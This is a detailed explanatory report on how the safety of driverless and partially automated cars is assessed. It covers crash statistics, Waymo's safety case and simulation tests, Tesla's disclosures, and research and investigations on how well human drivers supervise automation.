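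Showing that a single software version is safer than human drivers is much harder for deaths than for common crashes. Suppose one version runs on Waymo's whole fleet for six weeks, or about 23 million miles. Human drivers would have about 88 injury crashes over that distance. If the new version had 16, which would match Waymo's average, the confidence interval would imply a reduction of at least 70 percent. Human drivers would have only about five serious-injury crashes over the same distance, so the new version would need to have none to show any improvement. Waymo can therefore compare each version with human drivers on injury crashes within weeks, but for rarer outcomes it needs evidence from older versions.

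The simplest way to use that evidence is to pool all the miles, as Waymo does. It argues that splitting them by version would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. More than a third of its miles were driven in the first half of 2026. Waymo also notes that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling gives a good estimate of the average effect but can hide a bad release. If the newest version were no better than human drivers, its first 10 million miles would add only about two serious-injury crashes to the total.

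Jang's model uses partial pooling as a compromise. It includes separate effects for cities and software versions, but pulls estimates based on little data towards the overall average. Jang tried the approach on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. Each city's own record received a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of every estimate came from the pooled average. Partial pooling predicted crashes better than treating each city separately. However, these weights are for cities, and two software versions could differ more than two cities do.

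Bayesian methods start from a probability for each possible crash rate and update it as miles accumulate. With few or no crashes, the starting probabilities can determine the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method then uses the least favourable starting probabilities that fit those beliefs.

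Suppose the assessor believes, with confidence θ, that a car's death rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate p. In the worst case, the rest of the probability sits just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from a good one. To be 95 percent sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor then needs ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε) miles without a death, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 69 million miles if θ is 90 percent and 476 million if it is 10 percent. At 50 percent, it is about 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure. Most of the saving at 90 percent comes from the starting belief, so the assessor needs good evidence for that belief before the car drives.

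Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80 percent about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Beyond a certain point, additional miles without a death by the old version raise the requirement, because they make it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good and so that the new one is worse.

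In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao apply similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, 1,000 traffic situations without a failure in winter count as about 120 in summer. The software stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work. These methods are a sensible way to give old miles partial credit.

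Leading indicators, such as near misses and hard braking, are another way to judge a new version quickly, because they happen far more often than crashes. They work only if their relationship to crashes stays the same. If engineers make a car brake less often, for example, it will have fewer hard-braking events but may hit more people. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, though they consider forecasts of disengagements useful for planning.

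Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records of a safety monitor's errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if they don't separate needless interventions from failures to intervene when needed. This can happen even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously.

A fleet's rate of minor crashes is an imperfect guide to its rate of severe ones. By Waymo's figures, about one in 18 of human drivers' injury crashes involves a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 60 of Waymo's. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would predict ten serious ones instead of the actual three. That error makes Waymo look worse than it is, but the same method could make another fleet look safer than it is.

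### The limits of testing before release

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical flight systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (journal version 1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

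Fixing bugs along the way doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from tests of a real program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for a time t₀ without failure should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After two million miles without failure, the observer could therefore give only a 50% chance that the next two million will also be free of failure. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault,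 possibly worse than the old one, and that testing can rule this out only through another long run without failure.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini explain that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the way later writers often cited the earlier work, as if it had set a numerical limit.

For driving, the limit is less severe. At an average of 25 mph, human driving causes about 0.27 deaths per million hours, roughly 270 times the rate allowed for those flight systems. Thousands of taxis can also log hours at the same time. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation, the software engineer Derek Jones objected that its fleet of 100 cars was arbitrary, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*,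 replied that the RAND calculation concerned whether a car is safe enough to release on a large scale, and a fleet of 100,000 would already be a large-scale release.

A large fleet can eventually drive enough miles for even its death rate to be measured, but the people around it bear the risk in the meantime. The company therefore needs other reasons to think its cars are safe before it removes the driver. Kalra and Paddock recommend combining road tests with simulation, tests of specific scenarios and limited pilot services, though they expect some uncertainty to remain.

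## Safety cases and simulated tests before the driver is removed

Before a company removes the driver, it has no driverless crash record, so it has to predict how the car will drive from engineering analysis, simulation, test tracks and road tests with an employee at the wheel. Companies usually assemble this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, stronger evidence at this stage reduces the number of miles the car must later drive without a death to demonstrate its safety.

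### What a safety case contains

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues explain how Waymo, their employer, builds its safety case. The top claim is that the driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable. UN and EU rules use the same idea, with human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). But the "unreasonable" level of risk still has no concise definition for automated driving, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues note in *Risk Management Core* (2023), so each company has to choose and defend its own thresholds.

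Waymo divides the top claim by type of hazard. In the earlier example of the motorcycle in the neighbouring lane, a blind spot between the sensors would be an architectural hazard, and a tendency to cut in too closely would be a behavioural one. Depot staff sending the car out with a dirty lens would be an operational hazard.

For each way of testing the system, Waymo then states an acceptance criterion, the result that would count as safe enough. It argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the tests give credible evidence that the system meets it. For example, the criterion might be that the software avoids collisions at least as well as an attentive human. A critic could object to that benchmark, or accept it but doubt that the simulations are realistic. Waymo records each argument in a table with links to the evidence, a statement of its limits and the reasons for rejecting alternatives.

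This structure helps the company find gaps. For example, Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover dangerous situations that other people start, with all of the car's equipment working. They provide no evidence about conflicts the car starts or about driving with a failed camera, so the safety case needs other methods for those.

### Four standards, and why neural networks fit one of them badly

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for handling faults, such as a dead sensor or a bug in the code. Engineers work out what each fault could lead to and rate the danger by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the people involved could still prevent the harm. A higher rating requires a stricter development process. The engineers write requirements, trace each one to a part of the design, and test that part against it.

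A neural network fits this process badly. The individual numbers it learns in training don't correspond to written requirements. If the network misses a motorcycle at dusk, nothing has broken, so a search for faults won't find the problem. The danger rating also fits badly, because it traditionally takes into account what a driver can do in time to prevent harm. Favarò and colleagues note that it does not yet account for what the driverless car itself can do.

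ISO 21448 fits the missed motorcycle much better because it covers hazards that arise without a fault. Engineers look for conditions, such as low sun, in which a working system does something dangerous. They then improve the system or keep it out of those conditions. They also keep searching for conditions they haven't thought of, though it is hard to know when they have searched enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI in road vehicles. Developers have to set safety requirements for the AI component, justify their choice of training and test data, and watch for remaining errors after release. The data partly replace the written specification that ordinary software would have. If the operating domain includes dusk, for instance, the developers need evidence that their test data include enough motorcycles at dusk.

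UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address and leaves the format to the company. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so a company could follow it carefully and still choose a threshold that others would find too lax.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo reviews its evidence again before any major change, including safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria for this review.

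| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
| --- | --- |
| System safety | Hazards from failures, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous moves by others, compared with a model of a human driver |
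| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
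| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring of cars in service catches new dangers |

Several of these criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. A release can do well in simulation and still fail because engineers have left too many known risks unresolved.

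Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the review, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that falls short. The board weighs the twelve results together, without a formula that combines them into a score. A single event can still block a deployment, and Favarò and colleagues write that this has happened.

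The board can also approve a release with limits on the fleet's total mileage, its mileage in each city and the speed of the rollout, which is sensible when the safety prediction is uncertain. If the company fears that a new version could cause one serious-injury crash every five million miles, it can cap the first stage at one million miles. Even if the fear is justified, the expected number of such crashes in that stage is 0.2.

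The 2025 paper omits the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before agreeing on minimum values. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo checks, but they mostly don't know how well the software must perform to pass.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Fatal crashes are too rare for a company to wait for its own, but it can reconstruct those involving human drivers. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) did this for Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's first driverless service area. Waymo's researchers started with every fatal crash there from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes that Waymo's cars would not face, such as those outside the operating domain (Waymo, *Replaying Real Life*, 2021).

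The researchers simulated the remaining 72 crashes, each time replacing one of the vehicles with a car driven by Waymo's software. For many of the crashes, they ran a separate simulation for each of the two vehicles, for a total of 91 simulations, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self-driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes*.

When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. This was the easier test, because software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights won't start a crash that a human caused by speeding or running a light. In the harder test, the software replaced the other driver, who had to respond. It avoided 82 percent of those crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In the remaining 8 percent, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

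The reconstructions are good evidence that the software doesn't repeat the mistakes behind these particular deaths, but they can't show how often it makes mistakes of its own. If it sometimes mistook a plastic bag for a child and braked hard on a fast road, a set of crashes involving human drivers would be unlikely to include that situation. The researchers also generated the sensor data artificially, so the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced what cameras and lidar would have recorded.

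### Comparing the software with an attentive driver

Avoiding 82 percent of crashes would mean little if an alert human could do the same. Waymo therefore built a model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. No real driver meets this standard all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away.

The main part of NIEON predicts how long the driver takes to react. People respond quickly when a danger becomes obvious at once and more slowly when it develops gradually. The researchers measure a "ramp-up time", from the start of the surprising event to the point where the evidence for it is complete, and fit a straight line to data from human drivers:

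response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

With an invented intercept of 0.4 seconds and slope of 0.8, NIEON responds after 0.8 seconds if a pedestrian runs out and the ramp-up takes half a second. If a car drifts across the lane line over two seconds, NIEON responds after 2 seconds. At 30 mph, NIEON's car travels about 11 metres before the response in the first case and 27 metres in the second. Lowering the intercept by 0.2 seconds shortens both distances by nearly 3 metres, much like choosing a person with quicker reactions from the population. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes that test stricter.

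Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) followed up the Chandler study with *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which compared NIEON with Waymo's software in the 16 cases where the software had entered a conflict and had some chance of avoiding the crash. The software avoided 12 of the crashes. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent overall, compared with 84 percent for NIEON, and did better than NIEON in every case. NIEON started with the speed and position that Waymo's software had before the conflict, so the comparison isolates the emergency response. If the software had approached more slowly than a typical driver would, NIEON benefited too. The sample of 16 cases is also very small.

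Waymo uses a much larger set of tests for releases. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for the start of driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Nearly half involve a pedestrian or cyclist. In one, someone jumps out of the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Waymo stages many of the scenarios on a test track, records the sensor data and replays them in simulation with each new software version. It generates synthetic data for scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical to stage.

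The researchers sort the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software passes if, in every group, it has no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON, so good results with cars can't make up for poor results with cyclists. In each scenario, the researchers simulate NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best outcome. This gives NIEON an advantage over a human driver, who has to choose in an instant. The software passed in all groups.

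To check the simulator, Waymo ran about 70 of the scenarios on a track with soft dummies and the same software. The simulator had to predict at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. This is useful evidence, but it covers only pedestrian and cyclist dummies, because Waymo can't safely let its car hit a real vehicle at speed.

Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the test results don't provide a crash rate. The tests also don't count secondary crashes. For example, the car can pass a pedestrian scenario by braking hard, even if the vehicle behind then runs into it.

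### What a simulated crash rate depends on

To estimate a crash rate, a simulator needs traffic in which dangerous events happen as often as they do in reality. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulator for this purpose, based on recorded traffic and crash statistics. Realistic traffic is mostly uneventful, so the simulator makes dangerous behaviour much more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the simulator has them do it every 10 miles. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. The researchers estimate that this kind of method reduces the amount of simulation needed by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

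One study tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated runs and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles. Its figure for human drivers is one every 538,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was more than 2,000 times as high. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of everything and the state of the traffic lights. Autoware might have done even worse with real sensors, which make mistakes.

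The correction works only if the assumed frequencies are right. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be half what it should be. This hardly matters for Autoware, because a planner estimated to be 2,000 times worse than a human would still be at least 200 times worse if the estimate were off by a factor of ten. But a company that wants to show its software is 20 percent safer than human drivers would need a far more accurate traffic model, and it couldn't use the simulation to prove that accuracy.

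Test results also depend on how the simulated drivers react. In another TeraSim test, a car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which braked to a complete stop and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Waymo's scenario tests leave out this kind of knock-on crash. How often it would happen on a real road depends on how quickly the driver behind reacts, so a simulator with overly alert drivers would produce too few of these crashes.

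Waymo has to make similar assumptions when it simulates what would have happened if an employee had not taken over during a road test. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes Waymo's models of other road users, which were based on human crashes and near-crashes. For the published results, the models produced a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary and a distracted one might have reacted too late.

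### Objections to the companies' evidence

Waymo sets the criteria, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed, which draws much of the criticism. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long called for assessors independent of the developer.

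Favarò and colleagues respond to Leveson directly. Waymo added the columns for limitations and counter-arguments to its tables to address her concern. Different people write the safety case and run the tests, and another reviewer checks the case for bias. These are real safeguards, but all the reviewers that Favarò and colleagues describe work inside Waymo. The company has since brought in outside auditors for parts of its operation, including remote assistance. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows a sound process, but it shows whether the company's thresholds are strict enough only if the auditor examines those too.

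Koopman's other main concern is hazards that nobody has thought of. He argues that driving may have a "heavy tail", with so many different rare surprises that fixing them one at a time makes little difference. Suppose the software would handle 1,000 kinds of surprise badly, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. A car would then meet one every 100,000 miles on average. After roughly ten million miles, the company would have found and fixed about 100 kinds, but its cars would still meet one of the rest every 111,000 miles.

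Waymo has published a rare check of how well its library of simulated tests covers conflicts on real roads. Before opening in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it reviewed 419 cases from road tests in which an employee had taken over and the simulator predicted that someone else would otherwise have started a collision. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25 percent). Many of these involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unusual ways. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the library already covered most conflicts and that road testing is a good way to fill the gaps. But a library that misses a quarter of a new sample is far from complete, and Waymo can add only conflicts it has encountered.

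The heavy-tail argument also has a weakness, because a car can often get through an unfamiliar situation safely by slowing down. Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes since then suggests that its software handles most unexpected situations safely, although regulators and the public could not have known that in advance.

They also had little chance to check the evidence. Favarò and colleagues say their 2023 paper presents methods rather than results, and it does not contain the safety case. Waymo argues that publishing its methods invites scrutiny and gives the industry a model, since companies have not agreed on how to judge readiness. Waymo published more than the law required, but not enough for anyone else to repeat its judgement that the cars were ready. Other information is missing across the industry. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Senator Edward Markey reported that every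 company he asked had refused to disclose how often its cars need remote help.

### What Tesla has published about removing its monitors

Tesla doesn't appear to have published a safety case, release criteria or simulated test results for removing the safety monitors from its Robotaxis, though it may have a thorough internal case. Waymo hasn't published its full case either, but it has published its methods, so outsiders can criticise them.

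The closest public equivalent is Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence the company prepared for European approval of FSD (Supervised). It includes more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each an encounter with a feature such as a traffic light or roundabout. Tesla reports a pass rate above 99 percent and no safety-critical events. At roundabouts, the car passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 tests and failed about 77. Most of those failures may have been harmless, but a driver was there to correct any that weren't.

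Tesla says the driver is part of the system. It argues that judging FSD (Supervised) on its manoeuvres alone would misrepresent the design, because safety also depends on driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over. Tesla's document therefore can't show that the software is safe without a driver.

Most of what Tesla has made public about removing the monitors is the order in which it did so. By December 2025 it was testing cars with nobody inside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Public rides without monitors began a month later. InsideEVs reported that Elluswamy wrote then that Tesla would start with "a few" unmonitored cars among the monitored ones and raise the proportion over time. Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* that employees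 at first followed in separate cars.

Starting small was a sound precaution, and Waymo also limits its early mileage. But Tesla doesn't appear to have said what results it required before removing the monitors, or what would have made it put them back. The first months of driving covered too few miles to make up for this. At the average rate for Waymo's cities, human drivers would have had only one or two injury crashes over the 380,000 driverless miles that Tesla had counted by late July.

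## Experiments and crash investigations on people who supervise automation

Before Tesla removed the safety monitors from its Austin taxis, customers had supervised FSD for years, and the taxis had carried riders with monitors on board for about seven months. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the software's mistakes the customers and monitors caught.

### A simple model of supervision

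If a car's software makes f errors per mile that would cause a crash without intervention, and the supervisor catches a share p of them, the car and supervisor together crash f × (1 − p) times per mile. A car that would crash once every 20,000 miles on its own would crash once every two million miles with a supervisor who catches 99 percent of these errors.

Because an attentive driver can make up for poor software, nobody can work out f from the crash record alone. Counts of interventions help a little, but people sometimes intervene needlessly, and nobody sees what the car would have done otherwise.

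If a supervisor who catches 99 percent of the software's errors slips to 98 percent, the number of crashes doubles, and the supervisor would probably never notice the change. If the software makes an error every 20,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one only every 20 months. If the software became ten times better, the wait would be almost 17 years, so most drivers would have no practice at catching errors and little reason to expect one.

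In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask those operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She noted that people are bad at watching machines and that the skills needed to take over fade without use. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to cars, arguing that drivers pay less attention and become less able to resume control as the automation improves.

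Drivers can also become inattentive without using a phone. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, their minds wander because supervising is monotonous, and a driver who has lost track of the traffic needs time to catch up and may not have it in an emergency. So p will probably fall as f falls, but the theory doesn't predict by how much.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

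Victor and colleagues tested drivers on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up for the 76 drivers in two of the experiments. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. The researchers explained that the system had limits, such as with objects in the lane, and told participants to step in whenever necessary. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

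The Volvo followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 43 mph without trouble. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead, which left three seconds to react. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it. The 30 participants who had to keep their hands on the wheel reacted no sooner than the others and crashed about as often.

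For this one hazard, p, the share of errors in which the driver prevented a crash, was about 72 percent. At that rate, software that makes an error every 20,000 miles would crash every 71,000 miles. The 72 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary roads, because many errors there leave drivers more than three seconds to react, and people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm.

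Pipkorn and colleagues also report that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. This evidence is limited because participants rated their trust after the event, when those who had crashed had an obvious reason to say they had relied on the car. The glance data don't have this problem, and they show that about 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour.

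### What drivers do over weeks of use

Studies on public roads can't stage emergencies, so they measure attention. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed where drivers looked before and after choosing to switch Autopilot off on a highway, in 290 cases. Their glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. The most common were down or to the centre console for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 percent of these lasted more than two seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 63 metres. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between glances.

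*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found that the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent right after drivers switched Autopilot on.

Drivers can also become more disengaged as they gain experience with automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of Volvo's Pilot Assist in which drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month of use. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when they drove manually.

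A later Volvo study, reported in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 29 volunteers for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on. The group with the newest version, which had updated attention reminders, did such things for more than 30 percent of the time the system was on. Some of the difference may arise because drivers switch the system on when they already want to do something else, such as answer a message.

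The same institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the car's warnings. The car first showed a grey icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light, then sounded one tone, then two. If the driver still did not respond, it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

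The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first stage. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| Change from the first week to the fourth | |
| --- | --- |
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | Up 26 percent |
| Rate of escalated warnings | Down 64 percent |

Although the number of escalations fell, the video recordings show that drivers spent more time looking away and doing other things around the warnings than they had at first. They also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each warning. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. The study had 14 drivers and no crashes to analyse, so it can't measure the effect on safety, but it is good evidence that a fall in serious warnings doesn't mean that p is rising.

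### What steering sensors and cameras miss

A car can't measure attention directly, so engineers measure behaviour that usually goes with it. The Teslas in that study used a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. It misses hands that rest on the wheel without turning it, and about half of the warnings went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained of the same false alarms. Drivers can also avoid warnings without paying attention, by nudging the wheel while reading a phone or by hanging a weight on it.

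A camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes can detect a driver who is reading a phone, and Tesla has since made its cabin camera the main monitor for FSD. Cameras can lose track of the eyes in the dark or behind sunglasses. Mueller and colleagues also point out that no system on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. Even a perfect eye tracker would not have flagged the 21 drivers in Sweden who were looking straight at the obstacle.

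Monitoring also takes time to work. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS calls for two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within ten seconds of the driver looking away. Within 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind or start an emergency slowdown. Lexus's system took the first step after four seconds and the second after 16. At 70 mph a car travels more than 300 metres in ten seconds, so a reminder is no help against an obstacle 60 metres ahead and can only encourage better habits beforehand. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported that Tesla was among the manufacturers whose safeguards IIHS rated "poor".

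Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' system and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. In a survey of 1,260 owners, drivers whose systems stay on were 40 to 48 percent less likely to take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. These figures come from answers to an online questionnaire, and the brands differ in other ways, so the design still needs to be tested on the road.

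### Whether partial automation prevents crashes at all

IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, found little evidence that cars with partial automation crash less. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, according to figures published by the driver-safety company eDriving. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce these claims further. An earlier HLDI bulletin had suggested that ProPILOT might reduce losses because drivers use it more than ordinary adaptive cruise control.

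This evidence has two weaknesses. The cars were 5 to 11 years old, and FI Magazine reported that IIHS accepts newer systems could do better. Insurance claims also cover all of a car's driving, including miles with the system off. If owners used ProPILOT for a fifth of their miles and it prevented 20 percent of crashes in those miles, total claims would fall by only 4 percent, which would be hard to detect. The findings are evidence against a large benefit from those older systems, but they don't show how well today's FSD works.

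### The Uber death and the first Autopilot investigations

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an employee at the wheel to supervise, but she was watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, found that both the software and the operator had failed. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not correctly predict her path. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking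 a system that has worked well so far. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its operators but rarely did. The case is a reason not to assume that p will be high because the supervisor is a paid professional.

The NTSB's early Autopilot cases involved customers. In 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the steering sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Two years later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X steered into a damaged highway barrier while a game was running on the driver's phone. The sensor did not detect the driver's hands in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that steering torque was a poor way to measure attention.

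Ford has had this problem too. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers the agency's investigations of two crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In both, a Ford using the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA, which can require recalls, opened its own Autopilot investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, longer than the drivers on the Swedish track had. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak given how freely they could use the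 system.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. A software update added more prominent alerts, more checks on attention and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The update was mostly meant to make drivers more likely to catch the system's failures rather than to make those failures less frequent.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the update was enough. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. The crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, since even an effective update would prevent only some crashes. To judge its effect, NHTSA would need to compare the crash rate per mile with Autopilot on before and after the update. But it is hard to see why Tesla let drivers switch off some of the additional safeguards if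 it believed they were necessary.

### FSD in poor visibility and at red lights

So far the model has treated f as constant, but software makes more errors when its cameras have a poor view. Suppose glare and fog affect 1 percent of a car's miles, and the software errs once every 100,000 miles in clear conditions but once every 2,000 miles in poor ones. If the driver catches 99 percent of the errors in clear conditions and only 80 percent in poor ones, that 1 percent of miles produces about 90 percent of the crashes. Cars therefore need to warn their drivers when visibility drops.

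NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 whether FSD does this. The investigation started with four crashes and in March 2026 became an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often comes before a recall, covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents for review. In the crashes NHTSA had examined, FSD failed to recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact.

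Tesla began work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that gaps in its data prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD on, so the agency suspects that Tesla reported too few.

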